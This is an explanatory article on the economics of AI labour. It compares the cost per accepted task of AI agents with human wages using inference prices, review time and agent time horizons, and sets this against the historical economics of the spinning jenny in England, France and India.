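# When falling inference costs make mass deployment of AI workers cheaper than human labour

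## AI copies, inference and the question of timing

Inference means running a trained AI model to do work. Each run costs money for chips and electricity, but the price of a given quality of work has been falling fast. If it falls far enough below human wages, employers could run AI models by the million to do work they now hire people to do. Economists and AI forecasters have been asking since the 1990s when that might happen and how abruptly.

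### Training and inference

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers train the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, while an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power these chips supply, or the amount of it used, is usually called compute.

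Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to a request. If a user asks for a trip plan, for example, the model produces an itinerary from what training stored in its weights about geography, trains and restaurants. For most of the past decade, inference was cheap and uninteresting, and progress came from larger training runs. More recently, developers have got much of their improvement by letting models work for longer on each request. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and every step uses compute. A more capable AI can therefore cost more per task even in a year when computing gets cheaper.

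Developers can also trade training costs against inference costs. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, covers the usual methods. A developer can train a model for longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, or fine-tune a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both methods raise training costs and make each use cheaper. Sampling many answers and keeping the best reduces the training needed but makes each use more expensive. Epoch roughly estimates that ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold at the same performance, though the estimate is very uncertain and applies only over a few orders of magnitude. A company that expects to sell an enormous amount of inference therefore has good reason to spend extra on training.

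### Tokens and agents

Developers count and price text in tokens, which are fragments of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, and that 1,500 words are roughly 2,048 tokens. Customers pay one rate for input, the text that goes into the model, and a higher rate for output. According to OpenAI, output can include reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer the customer sees.

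Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. The previous version cost $10 and $50. At the new rate, 1,500 words of output cost about eight cents.

Eight cents is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because few jobs consist of writing 1,500 words at the first attempt. A more useful unit is the agent, one running session of a model that carries out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as one continuously running session. An agent rereads its files and notes as it works, and most of what it processes never reaches the customer. If an agent takes in two million tokens over a long task and puts out 200,000,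 Anthropic's rates bring the cost to $16 plus $8, or $24. If 1.8 million of the input tokens are text the system has already processed and stored, which Anthropic charges at only $0.20 per million, the total drops to about $10. The token counts are invented, but Anthropic does price tokens this way, so the cost of a task can vary widely even when the model stays the same.

### Why a second copy costs so little

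AI copies are agents that run at the same time from one trained model. A human worker takes about two decades to raise, and each new surgeon or bookkeeper has to learn the job from the beginning. A model's skills are stored in a file, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run a thousand copies, each with everything the model learned in training. Each extra copy costs only the compute it uses. The copies also share the model's faults, so if one makes a mistake reliably, they all do.

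According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes only a few dozen. Because the training cost is spread over every copy, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than any society could spend on educating one person. With more chips, a developer can run more copies and also train a better model, whose copies get more done with the same compute.

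The chips used to train a model can run copies of it once training ends. *Counting AGIs*, an online essay about how many human-level AIs the world could run at once, goes through a calculation by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with 3×10^25 arithmetic operations over 115 days, which implies hardware capable of about 3×10^18 operations per second. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each weight in the model, or about 10^12 for a model of GPT-4's presumed size. The training hardware could therefore produce about three million tokens per second. Davidson allowed ten tokens per second for each human equivalent (about 450 words a minute, a generous estimate of human speed), which gave him 300,000 copies.

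GPT-4 could not do most jobs, so this is not equivalent to 300,000 workers. But when a model can do a job, its developer will already own, on the day training finishes, enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands of copies. The developer may prefer to use some of those chips to train the successor, and the essay cites an estimate that the best split between the two uses is close to half and half. Even half would add workers far faster than education or immigration could.

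### Able, cheaper, widely used

People who disagree about when AI will "take over" a line of work are often dating different events. One may mean when an AI can do the task, another when it does the task for less than a person would cost, and a third when most workplaces have an AI doing it. These dates can be years apart, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Whether an AI can do a task depends a good deal on who judges the work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real paid freelance projects and measures how often its result is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for the previous version. The same month, Epoch AI tried that model and five others on work from its own offices and found that none met the standard it sets for employees. Ability also depends on the budget, because sampling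 many answers and picking the best improves results but costs more. A model may therefore be unable to do a task at $1 per attempt but able to do it at $100.

Even quite capable systems can do badly in that comparison. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied 420 computer vision tasks, which involve interpreting what one sees, across 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts on how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated what that accuracy would cost. For firms deploying systems on their own, automation made economic sense for only about 11% of the pay that goes to such tasks. Good accuracy was often affordable, but near-perfect accuracy cost disproportionately more, so the cheapest arrangement was frequently to automate part of the task and keep a person for the rest. The share rose sharply when all firms were assumed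 to share one system and its development costs. General-purpose models are closer to that shared case, so the 11% probably understates what is worth automating with them, although sharing does not remove the steep cost of the last few points of accuracy.

An unremarkable AI can also be far cheaper than a person. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) puts the full cost per minute of an Indian call-centre worker at four to five times that of a good commercial voice AI, which need not be a frontier model. The figure rests on industry pricing guides, because no authoritative study makes the comparison, and it doesn't measure the cost of resolving a complaint. If the gap in India is anywhere near that size, it should be larger in most rich countries, where wages are higher.

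After a technology becomes cheaper for its users, most of them still take time to adopt it, a delay called the diffusion lag. For AI, the same work on India points to jobs in which the law requires an accountable human, and to firms that automate and then reverse the decision. Wide use is also not the same as replacement. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by late 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends at that point, found no effect on overall employment, only signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations such as writing.

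### When AI labour becomes decisive

AI labour is economically decisive once it is cheap enough, and available in large enough numbers, to change employment, output or the pace of research. *Counting AGIs* says that if human-level AI takes so much compute that the world can run only a handful of copies, life just after its invention will look much as it did just before. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would change much more. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

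The number of AI copies needed differs enormously between the three effects. By the same essay's estimate, thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. A similar number of AI copies of the same quality could speed that work up substantially without showing up in employment statistics. AI researchers are also expensive, so a copy can cost a lot per hour and still be cheaper than a human researcher. Research at AI companies is therefore a likely place for the effect to appear first.

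Three quantities set the date:

- The inference price is the one that has moved most. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year.
- Hardware supply caps the number of copies. If demand for chips outruns production, compute can stay expensive however efficient the models become.
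- Wages are the other side of the comparison. They vary between occupations and countries, so the date does too, and they may themselves move once AI competes for the work.

The date when AI workers become cheaper than human labour matters mainly because of takeoff speed and the oversight window. Takeoff speed is how quickly the world goes from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms growth or research. The oversight window is the period in which AI labour is already useful but people can still check it, correct it and set rules for it. That period could be shorter if cheap copies arrive all at once than if expensive ones arrive slowly.

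### Where the question came from

Economists have worried about machines that replace labour outright since David Ricardo in 1821. The modern version of this worry, which takes account of falling computer prices, owes most to the economist Robin Hanson. In 1998 Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, used an internet mailing list to announce *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), a first formal analysis of machines that could substitute for human workers. He had in mind both artificial intelligence and "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains.

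Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats the economy as a range of jobs in which the human advantage over computers varies. Computers first take the jobs where people have the least advantage, then take over more as computing gets cheaper. In this model, "better" machines are machines that do the same tasks for less money, so "there is no special date when machine intelligence is 'invented'". The machine population grows as fast as the demand for labour requires, and economic growth could speed up tenfold or more. Hanson later presented the idea to a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which imagines billions of machine knowledge workers.

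In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the idea familiar with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, at 10 to 100 times human speed. The resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, which is the same reasoning as Davidson's. Amodei expected slow experiments, scarce data, and slow-changing laws and habits to limit the effect of extra intelligence at first, so he did not expect the world to change overnight.

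Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, mainly as a warning. Fortune (2026) reported his view that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century, and that it could exist within one to two years. By October 2026, Li and Bye had used the phrase as the starting point for an estimate that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents.

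Amodei's definition covers intelligence, autonomy, numbers and speed, but not price. If a million AI geniuses each cost more per hour than a surgeon, there would still be demand for them in drug discovery, chip design and AI research, but an insurance office would keep hiring human clerks.

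## When an AI costs less than a person for the same accepted work

An insurance office choosing between a clerk and an AI has to compare the cost per accepted task, which is everything the office spends to get one usable result, including failed attempts and human review. The cost threshold is the point at which the AI's cost per accepted task equals the cost of having a person do the task.

### The cost of one accepted task

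Suppose an agent attempts a task and a person checks the result. If the result is good, the person accepts it. If not, the agent starts again. Each attempt uses compute costing c. Each check takes r hours from someone who costs w per hour, which adds rw. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the office needs 1/p attempts on average: two if p is one half, ten if it is one tenth. The cost per accepted task is therefore

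(c + rw) / p

A person who needs h hours for the task costs hw, so the AI is cheaper when (c + rw)/p is less than hw. Strictly, w should be the full cost of employing someone, which in the United States is about 1.45 times the wage, according to the ratio Li and colleagues use. The examples here leave out this difference.

Suppose a task takes a person one hour. An AI agent's attempt costs $2 in compute and takes ten minutes to check, and half the attempts succeed, so each accepted task requires two attempts on average. At a wage of $60 an hour, each attempt costs $12 including checking, so an accepted task costs $24, compared with $60 for the person. At a wage of $6 an hour, each attempt costs $3 and an accepted task costs $6, the same as the person. That wage is the threshold, where an employer saves nothing by switching to the agent.

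Now let compute become 13 times cheaper, roughly a year's fall at the pace Epoch AI estimated in September 2026.

| Cost of one accepted task | $60 wage | $6 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $60 | $6 |
| AI, compute at $2 per attempt | $24 | $6 |
| AI, compute 13 times cheaper | $20.30 | $2.30 |
| AI, free compute | $20 | $2 |

Cheaper inference matters most where wages are low. The price fall cuts the AI's cost by 62% in the low-wage office and by 15% in the high-wage one. Where people earn $60, compute was only $4 of the AI's $24 bill, and the AI was already far cheaper than a person. Where people earn $6, compute was $4 of a $6 bill, and the price fall takes the AI from costing about the same as a person to costing much less.

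The bottom row is the minimum cost, because even with free compute the office pays for 20 minutes of checking per accepted task. Only quicker checks or a higher success rate can reduce that. If the agent succeeded only one time in six, checking alone would take an hour per accepted task, and the AI would not be worth using at any compute price.

The cost ratio is the AI's inference cost for a task divided by the human labour cost of the same task. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the other costs of using the AI. In the high-wage office, inference costs $4 and human labour costs $60, so the ratio is about 7%, but using the AI costs 40% as much as using a person.

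The example assumes that the reviewer earns no more than the worker and catches every failure. Both assumptions favour the AI. If the $6 office needs a $12 supervisor to do the checking, the AI's cost rises to $8 and the person is cheaper. If one accepted insurance claim in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $1,000, that adds an average of $10 to the cost of each claim, which is more than the compute costs.

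### A cutoff for many tasks at once

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, extended this comparison to a whole economy, as one part of a model of employment. In their model, every task takes a person one hour, but tasks differ in how much compute an AI needs to do them acceptably. A firm gives a task to AI if compute plus human review costs no more than the wage. Solving for the most compute-hungry task that still passes this test gives

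k* = γ(1 − v)w / p_X

- k is the compute a task requires, retries included, and k* is the cutoff. Firms use AI for every task at or below k* and people for the rest.
- γ (gamma) is the efficiency of AI. A task with requirement k uses k/γ units of compute, so better models raise γ.
- v is the human time, in hours, that goes into review and expected correction for each acceptable result. That makes 1 − v the human time the AI really saves.
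- w is the hourly wage.
- p_X is the price of one unit of compute.

In the one-hour example, v is a third of an hour, so the AI is cheaper than a person if the compute for an accepted task costs less than two-thirds of an hour's wage. That limit is $40 in the high-wage office and $4 in the low-wage one. The compute actually costs $4, so the low-wage office is again right at its limit.

Doubling the wage, doubling the AI's efficiency or halving the compute price would each double the cutoff. The effect of faster review depends on how long review takes at the start. Esposito and Zhang set v at 0.2, where eliminating review would raise the cutoff by only a quarter. In a job where review takes 0.8 of an hour, halving the review time would triple the cutoff.

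The amount of work that shifts from people to AI depends on how many tasks lie just above the cutoff. The model starts with task requirements spread evenly between 0 and 2 and AI doing a fifth of the tasks, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. If efficiency rose by half while wages and compute prices stayed the same, the cutoff would rise to 0.6 and AI would do 30% of the tasks. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and aren't based on measurements of real tasks. Compute prices would probably change, too. In the model, they rise as firms use more compute. A supplier without competitors could also deliberately keep them high, which slows adoption in the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026).

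### Longer tasks and the half-life of an agent

So far p has been fixed, but agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and estimated how long people need for each. It uses the results to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

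Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of the pattern. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. If the horizon is H, the chance of success on a task of length t is

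p = (1/2)^(t/H)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. It can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many steps that must all go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

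On this model, the average number of attempts doubles each time the task gets longer by one horizon, while the cost of a person rises only in proportion to the task's length. Suppose the agent in the $60-an-hour office has a one-hour horizon, and that compute and checking costs both grow in proportion to task length, so an attempt costs $12 for each hour the task would take a person. A two-hour task then costs $96 with the AI and $120 with a person, while a four-hour task costs $768 with the AI and $240 with a person. The costs are equal for a task of about 2.3 hours.

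Making compute 13 times cheaper moves that crossing point only from 2.3 to 2.6 hours, because checking is most of the cost of an attempt. Doubling the agent's time horizon would move it to 4.6 hours. In the $6 office, cheaper compute has the larger effect, moving the crossing point from one hour to 2.4 hours, while a doubled horizon would move it to two.

An employer can avoid much of this cost by checking the work in stages. If a four-hour job splits into four one-hour pieces, and someone can check each piece before the next begins, the job costs four times $24, or $96, instead of $768. In some work, though, a mistake in the first hour shows only at the end, and the employer has to pay for the whole attempt again.

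### Objections to a constant failure rate

METR's results fit the half-life model only loosely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. Human results fit the model even less well. Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

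Human time may also not be the right measure of a task's difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same exponential model to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but only as a baseline. Many of these puzzles depend on a single correct insight, so a puzzle that takes a person all day need not have many steps where a solver could go wrong.

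Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival that lets the failure rate change over time. If the curve's shape parameter is 1, the rate is constant. If it is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has lasted. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably does fall.

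The difference is worth a lot of money on long tasks. Here is the $60 office again, with a one-hour horizon, first with a constant failure rate and then with a shape parameter of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Person | AI, constant failure rate | AI, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $30 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| 1 hour | $60 | $24 | $24 |
| 2 hours | $120 | $96 | $69 |
| 4 hours | $240 | $768 | $236 |
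| 8 hours | $480 | $24,576 | $1,073 |

The falling rate moves the crossing point from 2.3 hours to about 4.1. An eight-hour task still costs more with the AI than with a person, but by a much smaller margin. A one-hour horizon is close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data in early 2025. Newer models have much longer horizons. An eight-hour horizon would multiply every length and dollar figure in the table by eight.

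When nobody can catch an agent's errors, a failure rate that falls during a task is worse than a constant one with the same 50% horizon, because the agent fails more often on short tasks. With a one-hour horizon and a constant rate, an agent is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. With a falling rate (a shape of 0.6), that drops to about three seconds. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit about equally well (each did better on seven models), but Ord calculates that their 99% horizons differ twentyfold.

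*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the more basic argument that curves like these can't show that failure rates fall during a task. Suppose the failure rate per minute is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. At longer lengths, agents fail nearly all the hard tasks, so most successes come from the easy ones. The combined curve then flattens, just as it would if agents became less likely to fail as they worked. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

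Zhao showed that running agents several times on the same task can help separate the two explanations. METR's repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling rate, and for five leading models in the older of two data releases, they pointed to a rising one. The finding of a rising rate depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and in the newer release it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

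Differences between tasks matter more to an employer than the shape of the curve, because they make retries less useful. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. An agent that has just failed at a task is quite likely to fail at it again, so dividing the cost of one attempt by the average success rate p understates the cost of trying until it succeeds.

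Suppose that in the $60 office the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 50%, but it needs an average of 5.6 attempts per task instead of two. Retrying until it succeeds then costs about $67 per task, which is more than the person costs.

When retries don't work, the office can do better by letting the agent try once and handing every failure to a person. It then pays $12 for the attempt and, half of the time, another $60 for the person, or $42 on average. This costs less than using people alone whenever c + rw is less than phw, which is the same condition as before. The cost threshold is therefore the same whether or not retries work, but the saving drops from $36 a task to $18 if they don't.

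### Set-up costs turn the comparison into an investment

Before an agent can handle its first claim, someone has to connect it to the office's records, set its permissions, write tests and teach the staff to check its work. The office pays for this once, however many claims follow. Esposito and Zhang leave such costs out of their main model, but note that a firm facing them would need future savings, discounted to today's value, to cover the investment. In symbols, if set-up costs F, the AI saves s on each task, and the office handles N tasks a year, the investment pays when

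N × s × A ≥ F

where A is the present value of one dollar a year over the life of the system. With a three-year life and a 10% discount rate, A is about 2.49.

If set-up costs $100,000 and retries work well, the $60 office saves $36 a task and needs about 1,100 one-hour tasks a year to break even, a little over half of one full-time job. If it has to hand failures to a person, it saves $18 a task and needs about 2,200. The $6 office, even after the 13-fold fall in compute prices, saves only $3.70 a task and needs nearly 11,000, the work of five or six people. So even when cheap inference puts a low-wage employer well past the cost threshold, it may still have no reason to invest unless it is large or set-up is also cheap.

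If a new model or a change in the office's software forces a rebuild every year, A falls to about 0.91 and the $60 office needs roughly 3,100 tasks a year instead of 1,100.

### Computer vision as a test case

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to real jobs is *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, January 2024), a study of computer vision. For each visual task, it examined how well a system would have to perform, what kind of system could reach that level, and whether a firm would save money by building it. Earlier research had measured "exposure", the potential for AI to affect an area of work, which is a poor guide to when firms will automate it.

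One example in a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) is a small bakery whose bakers check ingredients for spoilage. A camera and a trained model could in principle do this. But the bakery has only a few bakers, who spend a small part of the day on inspection, so automating it would save little, and the bakery would still have to pay for a system trained to recognise spoiled food.

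Like the bakery, many firms would not profit from automating the tasks that computer vision could do. Fortune (2024) reported that, because of large upfront costs, automation would be profitable for only 23% of these tasks, measured by pay. According to The Decoder, 36% of non-farm jobs in the United States included at least one task that computer vision could take over, but only 8% included one worth automating. Tasks that computer vision could do accounted for 1.6% of all pay, so those worth automating accounted for about 0.4%.

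These figures date from when a firm typically had to train a system for its own narrow purpose. They are useful for understanding how set-up costs hold back automation, but they are a poor guide to what a firm can now do with a general model paid for by the token.

### Automating part of a task

The 2024 study treated automation as a yes-or-no decision. In 2026, Li and colleagues revisited the same vision tasks but let firms choose how accurate a system to build and leave the rest of the work to people. A firm in their model keeps paying for better accuracy until an extra dollar spent on it saves less than a dollar of labour. The firm may reach that point immediately and automate nothing, reach it partway and automate some of the visual work, or reach it only after the AI can do all of it.

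The model estimates how much labour an imperfect AI system saves by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 possible species, and an AI narrows the list to five equally likely candidates. On a logarithmic scale, the AI has removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty, so the model counts it as saving about three-quarters of the biologist's time. The evidence for this rule comes largely from psychology experiments on reaction and reading times. The rule is harder to justify for professional work, where choosing among the last five candidates may take most of the time.

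The share of labour that an AI system saves depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. In one set of calculations, a small system saves 80% of the labour in a choice between two categories but only 35% in a choice among 500. A larger system, with more data and training, saves 91% and 75% respectively.

For firms that build their own systems, most of the 11% of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating comes from partial automation, which accounts for 8.4% of pay, while full automation accounts for 2.4%. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mostly because they are too small. The total is well below the 23% in the 2024 study, though both figures are rough. Giving firms the option of partial automation should not halve the share worth automating, so the drop probably reflects different estimates of costs and required accuracy.

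Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms acting alone, but not for shared systems. If all firms in a narrow industry group share one system, the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating rises from 11% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares one, it reaches 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8%. When millions of users share the cost, even near-perfect accuracy is cheap for each of them.

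Li and colleagues say that shared services for particular industries mostly don't exist yet. Their economy-wide figure is an upper bound because it assumes that one system fits every firm doing the same task and includes no separate cost for connecting that system to each firm's records and routines. If that connection cost an office $100,000, the office would still need about a thousand claims a year to justify the cost, even if someone else had paid for the model.

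## Past cases in which wages and prices set the date of mechanisation

Long before AI, farmers and spinners compared the cost of machines with the cost of human labour. A machine saved a certain number of days of labour each year, so whether it was worth its yearly cost depended on wages. Economic historians have reconstructed these costs for several machines, which makes it possible to check whether people switched when the machine became cheaper, though some of the answers rest on prices that nobody recorded at the time.

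### The spinning jenny in England, France and India

A spinning wheel twists one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a hand-turned machine that ran a dozen or more spindles off a single wheel. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France, the other large cotton producer in Europe, had about 900 in 1790, almost all of them in factories with state aid. The French knew about the machine. In 1771 John Holker, their Inspector General of Foreign Manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get one, and the government promoted copies of it. Bengal spun far more cotton than Britain and France together, but there is no record that anyone in India considered using the jenny.

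The economic historian Robert Allen put the difference down to prices. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated the return that a woman spinning at home would have earned by buying a small jenny. The calculation is the set-up cost test of the previous section, solved for the interest rate at which the purchase just breaks even:

J = the sum, for t = 1 to n, of (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t

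- J is the price of the jenny.
- w is a spinner's wage for a full day.
- ΔL is the number of full days of labour the jenny saves each year.
- m is the yearly cost of maintenance.
- n is the life of the machine in years.
- r is the rate of return.

The days saved depend on how much the woman spun before and how much faster the jenny made her:

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Here Y is the number of days a year she spins, D is the share of a full day she spends spinning, and P is her hourly output on the jenny divided by her hourly output on the wheel. In Allen's central case, she spins on 250 days a year for 40% of a full day and the jenny triples her output, which saves her about 67 full days a year.

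Some of these inputs come from eighteenth-century observers. The 40%, for example, comes from Frederick Eden's estimate that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound a day, but a woman with a family only two and a half pounds a week. Nobody recorded the cost of maintaining a jenny in a cottage, so Allen used the figure for the Ambar Charkha, a small spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s, which was 10% of the purchase price a year.

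| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Wages saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

The spinning jenny saved 67 days of labour a year in both England and France, but it cost an English spinner 134 days' wages and a French one 311. An English buyer recovered the price in two and a half years, while a French buyer needed almost nine of the ten years that Allen assumed a jenny lasted. Other investments at the time yielded about 15%, so on these figures the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a poor one in France.

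For India, Allen's central estimate is that a jenny would have lost 5.2% a year, and his best case is a gain of 7.3%. He warned readers to treat these figures very cautiously. He had no Indian jenny prices, so he scaled the English price by an index of capital costs, and he assumed that women earned half as much as male labourers.

Allen tested the result by assuming that the jenny doubled or quadrupled output and by varying the working day from 30% to 50% of full time. The return in England ranged from 12% to 59%. The return in France reached 15% only in the most favourable case.

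These tests leave out the price of the machine, which is one of the less certain inputs. Allen could find prices only for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles, and halved them to get a price for a 24-spindle model. If the price had been proportional to the number of spindles, a small French jenny would have cost 84 to 112 livres, not the 140 (2,800 sous) Allen used. At about 100 livres, the French return reaches 15%. This correction would make the English jenny cheaper too, so the gap between the two countries would remain, but the conclusion that the jenny was unprofitable in France might not hold.

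The jenny is one example in Allen's larger argument, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, that Britain had remarkably high wages and remarkably cheap energy, and that its famous inventions used more capital and coal to save labour. By the eighteenth century, wages relative to the cost of capital were as much as two and a half times higher in England than in France. Allen used this difference to explain invention as well as adoption. Hargreaves probably spent no more than £500 of a backer's money developing the jenny, but even that would have been wasted in a country where nobody would buy one. People turned the jenny by hand, so its history can test Allen's claim about wages but not his claim about coal.

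### What the spinner did with the time she saved

The formula assumes that the woman spins the same amount of yarn after buying the jenny as she did before. Her work falls from the equivalent of 100 full days a year to 33, and the machine stands idle for the rest of the year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that someone who had just spent months of earnings on a machine would surely either keep working and sell three times as much yarn or hire the machine out.

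They kept all of Allen's numbers and changed only this. A woman who still spins for 100 days produces as much with the jenny as she would have in 300 days at the wheel. The extra yarn is worth 200 days' wages instead of 67, and the return rises to 138.8% in England and 53.5% in France. Of the nine combinations of productivity and working hours Allen considered, only one now leaves the French return below 15%. The return is still much higher in England, but if the jenny was profitable in both countries, relative wages cannot explain why French spinners did not adopt it.

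The calculation values the extra yarn at the cost of spinning it by hand, which is reasonable for an early buyer of a jenny but too high once jennies are common and yarn is cheaper.

In the first reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (Allen, 2011) noted that the return from the jenny would remain much higher in England even on his critics' assumptions. According to *Losing the Thread* (Humphries and Schneider), Allen also suggested that spinners may have worked only until they reached a target level of consumption. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018) agreed that constant hours and rising output were more realistic. But it reported that the jenny still paid in England and not in France once the calculation included the other steps in making yarn, which are cleaning the cotton, carding it (combing it into a loose strand) and winding the finished yarn. Allen estimated that these tasks took 1.07 days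 for each pound of yarn, compared with one day for the spinning itself.

A machine that triples the speed of spinning therefore raises the output of a woman who does all the steps herself by only about 48%, because the time she needs for a pound of yarn falls from 2.07 days to 1.4. With 100 full days of work a year and the other inputs unchanged, the formula then gives a return of roughly 22% in England. In France, the savings over ten years add up to only about half the price of the machine. This is a rough version of the reply, not Allen's published calculation, but it shows how much the result depends on the work that the machine leaves unchanged, just as the cost of AI work depends on human review.

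Gragnolati and his co-authors later argued in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine* that labour-saving machines paid only where sales could grow enough to cover the initial cost, and that for some time only England had a large enough market. Wages still matter in this account, but high wages are not sufficient without enough sales.

### How much English spinners earned

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged Allen's premise that English spinners were well paid. Allen had relied on a handful of estimates, mostly from pamphleteers and travellers. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* uses 2,554 wage observations from account books, workhouses, spinning schools and other records between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Most fell well below the eight pence a day that Allen had assumed for a full-time spinner around 1750. After allowing for the type of source, fibre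 and worker, Humphries and Schneider found that wages rose by only 0.3% a year, with no peak just before the jenny. Most of the spinners in the records produced less than half the pound a day that contemporary writers had claimed a sturdy woman could spin.

Allen answered that the records show low earnings because most spinners worked part-time. Forty per cent of eight pence is 3.2 pence, which agrees well with the new data after 1730. He objected to the output figures because pupils attended spinning schools when they could not yet spin, and charities chose people who could not support themselves. In the only business in the sample he accepted as commercial, workers produced over ten pounds a week. He also pointed out that cheap female labour was a reason not to buy a jenny, since the jenny saved women's labour.

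Humphries and Schneider replied with 1,726 further observations. They argued that many women spun full-time whenever there was fibre to spin and little other work. The supposedly commercial business had begun as a charity and paid very little for poor-quality yarn. The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade. Allen divided Guest's price for spinning a pound of cotton by a typical woman's wage and got 1.09 days of work per pound, or about 0.9 pounds a day. Humphries and Schneider started from Guest's remark that three adults kept one weaver supplied for a fortnight and got a little over half a pound a day.

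A merchant who paid by the pound would not have cared how long the work took, so much of this dispute about hours matters less than it seems to. A woman who spun a pound a day for eight pence and one who spun half a pound a day for four pence both cost the merchant eight pence a pound. Low earnings are therefore compatible with expensive yarn, and the piece rate, the payment per pound, is better evidence. Humphries and Schneider's 2,187 observations of piece rates show no significant trend over time and no boom around 1760.

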